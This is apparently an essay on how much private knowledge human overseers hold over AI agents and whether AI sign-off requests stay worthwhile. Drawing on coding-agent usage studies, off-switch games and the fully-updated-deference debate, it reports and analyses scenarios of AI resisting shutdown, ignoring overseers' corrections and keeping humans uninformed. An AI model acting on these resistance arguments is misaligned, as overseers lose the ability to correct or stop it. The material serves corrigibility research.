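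Specific questions make better use of the AI's foresight. The engineer can say whether anyone is in the quarry without knowing about the tunnel, and the AI can choose that question because the answer could change its plan. The question also gives her information, much like the robot's request for review. She may wonder why the AI is asking and add that a farmer keeps sheep there. But the AI has to think of the question first, and skill in forecasting floods won't lead it to ask whether a village expects a call.

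In an open exchange, the engineer can also ask the AI whether it has read the crew's rota, which she could not find out from a bare proposal. But an open exchange takes time, and the hidden-profile experiments suggest that she and the AI may spend much of it on what both already know. The routine that Li and colleagues tried on AI agents could be adapted to guard against this. The AI would state the main effects of the release and what it has assumed about the people nearby. The engineer would then add one or two facts that the AI may not have, and one reason why the plan might be wrong. A water authority could reserve this routine for releases that nobody can stop once they begin, and have the AI ask one or two specific questions about other releases.

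## How fast is the overseer's advantage shrinking?

Nobody has measured the overseer's advantage directly. Researchers could do so by recording what an AI proposes for real decisions with the information it already has, then giving it the facts that only the overseer knows and counting how often its proposals improve. Repeating this every year would show how fast the advantage is changing. METR's trials with developers were relevant but could not separate missing knowledge from other causes.

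The closest measurements come from programming, where people direct AI agents for hours a day and the software logs every instruction, action and interruption. Researchers can use these logs to count how often people step in and sometimes to classify their reasons, but the logs don't show what a person knew and didn't say.

### Fewer interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

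Claude may have needed less help because it had more of the relevant facts. How much of the drop this could explain depends partly on why people interrupt. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by users in general. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 percent the user changed the requirements partway through.

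If the 32 percent also applied to the staff in August, about 1.7 of their 5.4 interventions per session supplied context or corrections. Removing all of these would have left 3.7, which would not explain the whole drop to 3.3. This is only a rough check, because the staff may have interrupted for different reasons from other users. The 32 percent also combines private knowledge, such as a developer explaining that an old customer still depends on a certain line of code, with corrections of programming mistakes, which may only make up for the agent's lack of skill.

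### Other explanations for the drop

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the agent was more skilled. A better programmer makes fewer mistakes for people to correct, even if it knows no more about their circumstances. Greater skill would explain the higher success rate as well as Claude having more facts would.

Interventions may also have fallen because the staff got better at giving instructions. If a developer used to interrupt the agent mid-task to mention the old customer and now mentions him at the start, there is one fewer intervention, but the agent still depends on her to learn about him.

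Users may also have come to trust the agent more. Anthropic found that new users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users who had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that they may also have been attempting harder tasks.

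People may also go along with an agent when they have good reason to question it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. When the analysis required a judgement call, 86 percent of the time they chose the option that the agent had been randomly set to favour. Because the option was random, the agent was not simply favouring what the analysts already preferred. If an overseer knows something useful but goes along with the agent anyway, the log will look the same as if they had known nothing.

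Among Claude Code users in general, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled. If some kinds of work need less correction than others, a shift toward them could lower the average amount of correction without any change in what the agent knows. We don't know whether the staff's work changed in the same way during the months when their interventions fell.

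Finally, the agent may have asked for a fact before anyone needed to interrupt. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An answer to such a question can pass on as much private knowledge as an interruption. If questions replaced interruptions, the overseer's advantage may not have shrunk at all, and the agent may just have been making better use of it.

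Later counts from Claude Code will be hard to compare with these. At the time of the February study, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a switch to automatic approval for several subscription plans, so a further fall in manual approvals would be partly due to that switch.

### What people still contribute

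A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

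We would expect a split like this if people mainly contributed their intentions and the agent contributed skill. But people can make decisions without knowing anything the agent doesn't. A user may choose between two designs because the choice is hers, even when Claude has all the facts she has. The 70 percent figure is also an average over the whole period, so it cannot show whether people's share of the planning is falling.

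The same study rated each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and noticed a case it would mishandle at the end of the month. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved her aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28 to 33 percent. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached it 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent.

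Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. If success had depended mainly on obscure facts known only to long-serving insiders, we might have expected a larger step between intermediate and expert. A working grasp of accounting is not private knowledge, since Claude was trained on the textbooks too, but it probably helps users ask for the right thing and notice when the answer is wrong. The expertise ratings are also not fully independent of the success ratings, because both came from the same transcript and the classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse.

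Anthropic notes that if expertise began to matter less, this would suggest models were starting to supply the judgement users now bring. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time and others 29 percent. Both groups improved over the seven months, but the gap between them did not change. However, this gap reflects the value of a programming background, and the value of an overseer's private knowledge could change without affecting it.

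*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from outside Anthropic that runs to September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 percent, by correcting its work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept rose from under 20 percent in February to over 50 percent in recent months.

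Developers were handing over more of the writing while still objecting to the agent's work in about half of all turns. Some objections contain no private knowledge. If a user reports that a test failed, for example, the agent could have found this out by running it. Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This may be compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude asks more often than people interrupt, since interruptions are also rare.

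Researchers have also tried to replace the user with a model. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions. For each session, an AI worked out what the user had wanted, what had satisfied her and what had prompted each request. The simulated user then read the conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next reply. Its replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones in content and style, or 45 when it had to write three in a row.

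The scores look low, given that each simulator came from the session it was imitating. But the test measures how well a model can imitate a person steering an agent, which takes much more than knowing what she knows. A rival simulator scored only 51 even though its instructions contained the user's later messages word for word. It already had whatever facts those messages contained, so it probably lost most of its points by choosing the wrong message for the moment or changing the wording. The scores therefore don't show that a model captures only half of what a user knows.

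### How agents gain situational knowledge

The usage data don't reliably show how fast the overseer's advantage is shrinking, but agents are clearly gaining new ways to learn about the people and places around them. They can remember information from earlier sessions, read an organisation's files and messages, or learn from recordings of people at work.

If an AI has memory, an engineer who tells it on Monday about her promise to a village doesn't have to repeat it on Thursday, because the AI can save a note and load it at the start of the next session. Claude Code loads stored project context in this way, according to Anthropic's June 2026 study. Some agents also run continuously. According to Fast Company Middle East, developers used a platform called OpenClaw to run such agents, which connected to the messaging services Slack and Discord, monitored systems and kept track of context.

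Cost can slow this down. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped such platforms from using its flat-rate subscriptions, arguing that they created unsustainable demand, and made their users pay by usage. Memory is also limited to what the agent has seen or heard. Once the engineer mentions her promise, the agent can remember it for years, but its memory gives her no reason to mention it. If she and the village later change the terms, the old note may mislead the agent.

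Agents with access to messages can learn things that nobody thought to tell them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has reorganised much of its work around agents. By August 2026, its agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, compile to-do lists from their messages and tell them what their next meeting is about (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

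The company's habits have changed to suit the agents. The same report describes work that people do privately, in direct messages or unlogged meetings, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". An employer can therefore reduce its employees' private knowledge without improving its AI, by encouraging them to talk where agents can read the conversation. Consent laws and confidentiality limit this, particularly in conversations with outsiders.

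But the agents still depended heavily on people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, though some of that input must have been approvals or choices that contained no new facts. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) cites an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein thinks that even with all this access, the agents lack a good model of the engineer's current goals and state, so they cannot judge when to interrupt her.

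Recording people's work for training is slower and more contentious. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would record what its employees typed and clicked as training data for AI models. Meta said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the tool, and Meta was letting employees pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

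Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had paused the programme after it let the whole company see sensitive data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended in September. This way of learning from employees lasted only a few months, even at a large AI company with strong reasons to want the data.

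Training an AI on recordings of people's work mainly threatens the value of their skill. A model trained on thousands of people's clicks may learn how to fill in a work order, but most facts about particular evenings will be out of date before the company has finished training it. Access to current messages is a greater threat to the advantage an overseer gets from knowing recent news.

### Why private knowledge refills

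Even if an AI learned everything the engineer knew this morning, it might lack something by lunchtime, because she keeps hearing new things. We can estimate how much private knowledge she will have at any time with Little's law, a result from the theory of queues that John Little proved in 1961:

average stock = arrival rate × average time held

For example, if 30 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, there will be 15 customers in the shop on average. For private knowledge, the stock is the number of relevant facts that the overseer has and the AI lacks. The arrival rate is how many new ones she learns each day. The time held is how long a fact stays in the stock before the AI learns it or it stops mattering.

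The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of any real workplace. Suppose 20 such facts arise each day. Nineteen stay private for 10 days, until somebody records them where the AI can read them. Nobody records the other, which matters for 60 days. The stock is then 19 × 10 + 1 × 60, or 250 facts. The table shows how it would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Facts awaiting a record | Facts nobody will record | Total stock |
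|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Recording is ten times faster | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| Recording is immediate | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Recording is ten times faster, but twice as many facts arise | 38 | 120 | 158 |
| Recording is unchanged, but the overseer learns half as much | 95 | 30 | 125 |

Recording facts ten times faster would cut the overseer's stock of private knowledge by about two-thirds. The cut would fall short of nine-tenths because some facts are never recorded. These make up only one in 20 new facts, but their share of the stock would rise from 24 to 76 percent, so most of the overseer's remaining private knowledge would be facts that an AI cannot get by reading faster.

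A single thorough interview would have only a temporary effect. Suppose the engineer tells the AI all 250 facts on one day and then goes back to her usual habits. At 20 new facts a day, she will have 100 facts the AI doesn't know after five days and 200 after ten. The number will be back at 250 after 60 days, so the AI has to keep learning for it to stay low.

The formula does not include the AI's foresight. A better forecaster could shorten the time some facts stay private by guessing them, but new ones would still arise. If AI speeds up an organisation's work, more facts may arise each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's engineers committed five times as much code as they had six months earlier. Much of the new information in that code comes from the agents and is already on record, so the engineers' private knowledge may not have grown as fast.

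The illustration overstates how useful recording is for short-lived facts, because it assumes that 19 of the 20 facts still matter when somebody records them. The crew will be in the riverbed for only one night, so they will have gone home before the AI learns they were there, whether somebody records the fact after one day or ten. The stock of such facts will not shrink until the AI learns of them within hours.

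The law also counts all facts equally, whether or not they could change the AI's plan. The stock could fall by 100 facts without affecting the value of the engineer's sign-off, while one new entry on a rota could remove most of the danger that made her sign-off worthwhile.

### When people stop learning the facts

An overseer's advantage can also shrink because she learns less. In the last row of the table, the stock halves although the AI has learned nothing. Some facts that only the overseer used to know are now unknown to both of them. If the engineer stops visiting the gate because the AI's forecasts have always been good, she will not hear the motor begin to stick.

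The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled a similar problem for society as a whole. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises their argument. People need general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how much risk they can bear, and they usually acquire both through the same effort. When a software engineer tracks down a rare bug, she fixes her own program. If she posts the solution on a public forum, she also adds to what everyone knows.

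An AI that gives accurate advice about a person's own case removes much of her reason to make this effort. She then contributes less to general knowledge, which people must keep renewing because the world changes. Once general knowledge falls below a threshold, learning becomes less worthwhile for everyone, so people learn even less and that knowledge falls further. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI can make them worse off. The economists propose a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, so that general knowledge can recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

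Whether this would happen depends largely on how much less people learn when AI advice improves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this effect. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. MIT's summary says that AI contributions would make a collapse less likely, but that public knowledge would still erode unless those contributions were very strong. The critique cites a 25 percent decline in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, as partial evidence for the model. That decline shows that people posted less, but they may have learned just as much and had fewer questions that an AI could not answer.

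The model is about general knowledge, whereas an overseer's advantage usually consists of facts about one place. But the same mechanism could affect her, because people often pick up such facts while doing something else. When the engineer drove out to check a river level, she also saw the state of the gate and met the foreman. If the AI's reading is so reliable that she stays in the office, she saves an hour but misses whatever else she would have learned on the trip.

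Anthropic's own workplace suggests how far this could go. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90 percent of Claude Code's own code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Perhaps no one ever understood all of such a large program, but the engineers could hardly keep up by reading. Hochstein cites an estimate from the company's employment report that a person in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a 168-hour week. A person in legal and policy work would need 26 hours.

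Staff may also learn less from each other. In an earlier study of its employees, Anthropic found that some collaborated less with colleagues as they worked more with AI. If people ask an agent the questions they used to ask colleagues, they miss whatever else those colleagues would have mentioned. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee now spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, and that even technical staff who manage nobody spend 16 percent more, though the company's growth explains part of the increase. Employees may therefore know less about the code and more about what other people want and plan.

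Changes in staffing could make the loss last longer. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50 percent more likely to move between departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025, and they may leave a good deal of local knowledge behind when they move. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly value judgement and autonomy relative to technical expertise in a particular field. This may make sense if agents supply the expertise, but a new employee with excellent judgement still has to learn which customers depend on which lines of code.

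Organisations can slow this loss. In the economists' model, people keep learning when it is hard to stop, as in professions with mandatory training, and when others can easily find and use what they learn. A water authority could require its engineers to visit each gate every month, whatever the AI forecasts. Most visits would look wasteful to anyone who judged them only by whether they changed that day's decision.

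### A forecast by kind of knowledge

Existing data can't support a single rate of decline, which would be misleading anyway because different kinds of private knowledge are shrinking at very different speeds. The following forecasts are judgements rather than research results. They cover the period to the end of 2029 and apply to organisations that let AI agents read most of their files and messages.

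| What the overseer knows and the AI does not | Expected change by the end of 2029 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in records the AI cannot yet open | Mostly gone | The organisation only has to grant access |
| Routine promises and plans | Down by more than half | People already write most of them down or discuss them in meetings that software can transcribe |
| Unwritten facts about equipment, software and customers | A steady decline | An agent with memory has to hear each fact only once |
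| Skill that depends on sound, sight or touch | A slow decline, but fast where there are good sensors | Models need recordings as well as ability |
| Sensitive promises and secret plans | Little change | People avoid putting them on record |
| Choices the overseer has not yet made | Little change | There is nothing to record until she decides |

The first two forecasts are the most certain, because they need no further progress in AI. Some organisations could reach that point within months. Others, such as hospitals and armies, may deliberately keep many records closed to AI for much longer.

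How fast the overseer's advantage in unwritten facts shrinks depends on whether agents learn to ask for information they don't have. If they do, an engineer with 20 years' experience could, over a year of ordinary work, pass on much of what she knows about her equipment. Otherwise, the agents will learn these facts only when problems reveal them, and some of what she knows will be lost when she retires.

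The decline of the overseer's advantage in skill is the hardest to predict. Microphones are cheap, but somebody has to realise that a sound matters before installing one, and there are many gates, pumps and valves to cover. The advantage will probably shrink fastest for types of equipment that thousands of organisations use, because one set of recordings can serve them all.

Sensitive promises could decline faster than the table suggests if people became as comfortable with AI listeners as they now are with email. The suspension of Meta's programme and professionals' reluctance to share their conversations are both evidence against this, but people have become used to more intrusive technology before. A digital twin may come to predict more of the overseer's future choices correctly, but the table still counts those choices as private until she makes them.

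## Is there still a reason to ask once the AI knows all the overseer knows?

Suppose the reservoir AI knew about the sticking gate, the promise to the village, the crew in the riverbed and the engineer's plans, and could forecast floods better than she can. She would then know nothing that the AI didn't. Whether the AI should still ask for her sign-off depends on why it was asking before.

### Half the facts each

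In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, as well as her own preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI gets some code for the job from another AI agent. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. (In Tong's warehouse game, the human's half of the information was her own values, whereas here both halves are facts about the world.)

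The AI can run the code at once, wait for her yes or no, or drop the plan. Running it at once amounts to disabling the off switch, because she has no chance to stop it. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| Her computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code does little harm on the newer one, but it fails to delete the files.

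If the AI never asks, it should run legacy code, which is worth 1 on average (3 or −1). Modern code is worth 0 on average (5 or −5), so whether the AI runs it doesn't affect the average. Each type comes up half the time, so the AI gets 0.5 on average.

If the AI always waits, the woman must decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 she refuses, because she is as likely to lose 5 as to gain 3. On version 2.0 she approves, which is worth 2 on average. Across the two versions, she and the AI earn an average of 1.

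The overseer and the AI do best if the AI waits for her sign-off on modern code and runs legacy code without asking, which earns 1.75. Her sign-off prevents the worst outcome, modern code crashing version 1.0. But if the AI always waited, she would refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it doesn't.

An AI that knew both facts would earn 2 without asking, by running only code that suits her computer. The pair could also earn 2 if the AI could tell her the type of code and leave every decision to her, or if she could tell the AI her version and let it make every decision. Garber and colleagues proved that, in general, if one side can report everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions.

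### When her knowledge adds nothing

Garber and colleagues call the human's observations redundant if they add nothing about the situation to what the AI has already observed. They proved that in this case there is always an optimal policy in which the AI never defers. If the AI's observations are redundant instead, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers.

The theorem applies even if neither side knows everything. The engineer and the AI may both be unsure how much rain will fall, as long as the AI knows all that she knows about the gate, the valley and the rain. Her observations can be redundant even when the AI does not know exactly what they are. For example, if she has heard only a garbled account of a work rota that the AI has read in full, the AI may not know what she heard, but her account would tell it nothing new about the crew.

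The theorem shows that the AI need not ask, but not that asking does harm. Suppose the AI in the file example knows both facts, drops unsuitable code and asks for a sign-off only when the code will work. If the woman understands this, she will approve every request, and they still earn 2. If she judges each request only by what she knows about her computer, she will refuse on version 1.0, and they earn 1.25. So in this game, once the AI knows everything she knows and shares her aims, asking for her sign-off never helps, and it does harm if she sometimes refuses.

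### A better-informed human whom the AI asks less often

Garber and colleagues showed that an AI can defer less often as the human learns more or as the AI knows less, although we might expect it to defer more.

Their example is a variant of the file game with three equally likely versions of the operating system. The code is equally likely to be type A, which works on versions 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on versions 1.1 and 2.0. Again, only the AI knows the type.

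| Her computer | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the woman can see only the first digit of her version number. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code would then lose 0.75 on average, and approves if it is 2. Later, when she can see the whole number, she refuses on version 1.0, where type B code would be a disaster, and approves on version 1.1, where the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2.

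The next table adds up the results over the three versions. It assumes that she doesn't know which type of code the AI has.

| What the AI does | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it without asking | +2 | +1 |
| Asks her when she sees only the first digit | +3 | +3 |
| Asks her when she sees the whole number | +1 | +6 |

When she sees only the first digit, the AI should ask about both types, but when she sees the whole number, it should ask about type B and run type A without asking. Her better information lets her stop type B code only on the one system it would crash. But her answers are wrong for type A, because she refuses it on version 1.0, where it works, and approves it on version 1.1, where it does not.

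With six equally likely combinations of version and code, the average result rises from 1 to 1.33, although the AI asks only half as often. Without any sign-off, the average would be 0.5 in both cases, so the overseer's knowledge now adds 0.83 instead of 0.5. This is another reason not to assume that an overseer's knowledge has become less valuable when an AI asks fewer questions.

Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the AI less information, or letting it communicate more, can make it defer less. In one of their constructions, an AI that always waits would almost never wait if it had one more message to choose from.

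If the human and the AI follow the best joint policy, extra information never makes their average result worse. But people may not follow it, partly because finding it is computationally hard in general. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who decides only from what she has seen and ignores what she could infer from the AI's request. Giving her more information can make the result worse, so an AI trying to get the best result may have a reason to keep her uninformed.

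These results prove that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how common they are in practice. Their game also has only one round, asking is free, the human is rational, and both sides have the same aims.

### Fully updated deference

In these games, the AI defers only because the human knows something it does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, have long argued that this is a poor foundation for safety. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. One proposal for making an AI corrigible is to leave it unsure of its goal and have it believe that people know more about that goal than it does. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, explains why this might fail.

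Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is the right one and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the first goal was wrong, and it considers the other two equally likely. A compromise between these would achieve, say, 50 out of 100 whichever is right. The programmers are less capable than the AI, but they know the right goal and would achieve 70 by themselves. Of these options, the AI does best by letting them switch it off. (The numbers are illustrative.)

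But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, find out from people which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If this would achieve 95, it is better than deferring. Once the AI has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

The argument also applies to ordinary facts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the inventors of the off-switch game recognised that a robot with another way to learn what the human knows might prefer to disable the switch first, then learn it from that source and decide. If the reservoir AI asks the engineer only because it lacks the crew's rota, it will stop asking once it can read the rota.

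Designers could try to make the AI believe that it can never learn which goal is right. Arbital objects that this would also remove its reason to defer. The AI has a reason to let people decide only if what they decide depends on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them.

### Is it harmless if the AI has learned correctly?

One reply is that an AI that has learned correctly does no harm when it stops deferring. If it knows what people want and has every relevant fact they have, it will ignore an order only when the order is a mistake. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a related proof about AIs that learn a person's goals while helping her. Such an AI will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to, provided that certain conditions hold, including that the AI knows what she has observed and that she never asks for an unneeded shutdown.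 An engineer who refuses 10 percent of safe releases does not meet the last condition, so the result does not guarantee that the AI would obey her.

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, debated the problem with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an uncertain AI will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He saw no problem with an AI that keeps observing if this is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it might do harm, the AI has a reason to ask first. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the true goal a probability of zero. He added that if the learned goal were slightly wrong and pursuing it gave people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

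Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it, and it may then act on a badly mistaken average of the goals it still considers possible. He doubted that anyone knows how to write a learning rule that would end up close enough to human values. Even a perfect rule would make the AI right without making it accept correction. If the programmers had left out a line of code, for example, the AI would not let them add it.

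Astral Codex Ten concluded that the dispute seems to depend on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's position makes sense if this could happen, and Russell's does otherwise.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has similarly argued that uncertainty about goals does not by itself keep an AI correctable once it has used all the evidence. Its designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers wanted corrigible AI because they thought such a procedure was very hard to find and hoped to manage without one. Christiano allowed that people could still be optimistic if AI systems are far from having used all the evidence, since uncertainty would be useful until then.

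### An objection the AI explains away

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small error can make an AI ignore the very person who could correct it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences while learning what they are.)

In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is a fact about the human's preferences that only she knows, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But in one case out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

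An AI with this error will take the risky action whatever the human tells it, because even 2 is better than 1. It is still unsure about θ, as it should be under the theory, but its uncertainty no longer affects its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and a loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

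Giving the overseer an off switch does not help if the AI can choose whether to obey it. The AI assumes that she gives the best order at least 99 percent of the time and otherwise errs at random. But according to its faulty formula, switching off is never the best action, so when she orders it to switch off, it wrongly concludes that she has made one of her rare mistakes.

If the designers instead hard-code the AI to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action first and switch the AI off if it disobeys. A sound AI then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, because she stops it in time, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty AI can find a way to avoid the switch, the average becomes negative again. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, that works despite large errors in the rest of the system, and that the AI has no incentive to remove.

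Testing whether an AI can predict its overseer may not reveal such errors. Carey considers a proposal to have an AI follow a person's choices for a trial period and then act alone only if it has predicted those choices accurately. The trial fails if the AI cannot tell two important actions apart. Suppose the reservoir AI records "release water" whether or not the engineer has telephoned the village first. It could predict all her releases, pass the trial, and then release water without telephoning the village.

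The AI can therefore stop deferring without harm if it really has learned everything relevant. But an AI with a faulty model could be just as confident that it has learned everything, so its confidence is not a good enough reason to stop asking. People need evidence from outside the AI's model, and the engineer's refusals are one source of it, even though some will be mistakes.

Designers could also build an AI whose deference does not depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an AI several goals in a strict order of priority, with safety goals such as respecting the off switch above its task. The AI considers the task only when choosing among actions that do equally well on the higher goals, so no gain on the task can justify disabling the switch. As *The Oversight Game* notes, Nayebi's guarantee does not require the AI to be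 unsure what people want. The AI would therefore still have a reason to defer after learning more, although its designers would still have to build the safety goals correctly.

### Reasons that do not depend on missing facts

A reason for requiring an overseer's sign-off depends on the overseer's private knowledge if it would no longer hold once the AI knew everything the overseer knows. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to think and behave, contains some reasons that depend on private knowledge and some that don't.

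The document discusses what Claude should do if, during a task, it finds evidence that the company using it is committing a massive fraud. One reason it gives for caution is that Claude "often operates with limited context about the broader situation". Claude may lack private knowledge, such as whether the evidence has a legitimate explanation, and whether other people already know about it or are investigating it. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking more drastic action on its own.

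The table lists this reason with others from the same document. The answers in the second column are not Anthropic's.

| Reason for caution | Would it remain if the AI knew all the overseer knows? |
|---|---|
| The AI has limited context | No |
| It cannot always check claims, take time to reflect or consult colleagues | Partly |
| People may deceive it into doing harm | Partly, since they may deceive the overseer too |
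| It may repeat the same error across many conversations | Yes |
| Plausible reasoning may lead it to a harmful conclusion | Yes |
| Training may have given it flawed values without its knowledge | Yes |
| People cannot yet verify that its values and abilities are good enough | Yes |

Flawed values can matter even when both sides agree on every fact. Suppose again that the AI counts a lethal release as a loss of 50 instead of 500, this time because of flawed training. If it and the engineer both put the chance of a crew in the riverbed at 1 percent, it will favor the release, which is worth about −4 by the human's values. Her refusal prevents that loss, although she knows nothing about the valley that the AI doesn't.

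We could treat the overseer's knowledge of the correct weight as private, just as the off-switch game treats preferences. This is useful if the AI is unsure of the weight and would accept her correction. If the AI is confident in the wrong weight, it will not think it lacks any information, so she needs the power to stop it as well as the chance to inform it.

A person may also have a right to decide because she owns the dam, is legally responsible for it or lives below it. This right does not depend on her knowing anything the AI does not, so it could justify requiring her sign-off even if that never improved a decision.

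Anthropic expects to give Claude more freedom to use its own judgement as "tools for context-sharing, verification, and communication develop". Context-sharing would supply the facts Claude is missing, and verification would let people check its values and abilities. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to value safety for its own sake, including not undermining legitimate human oversight, so that its behaviour does not depend on accepting the company's arguments.

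Supplying missing facts and checking an AI's aims call for different kinds of sign-off. To get missing facts, the AI should ask people who may have them, such as the engineer who had lunch with the foreman. To check its aims, people should also examine decisions it is confident about, choosing some at random so that it cannot predict which ones. Someone in another city who has never seen the gate, but who has more time and an independent flood model, may be better than the engineer at noticing that the AI gives too little weight to deaths.
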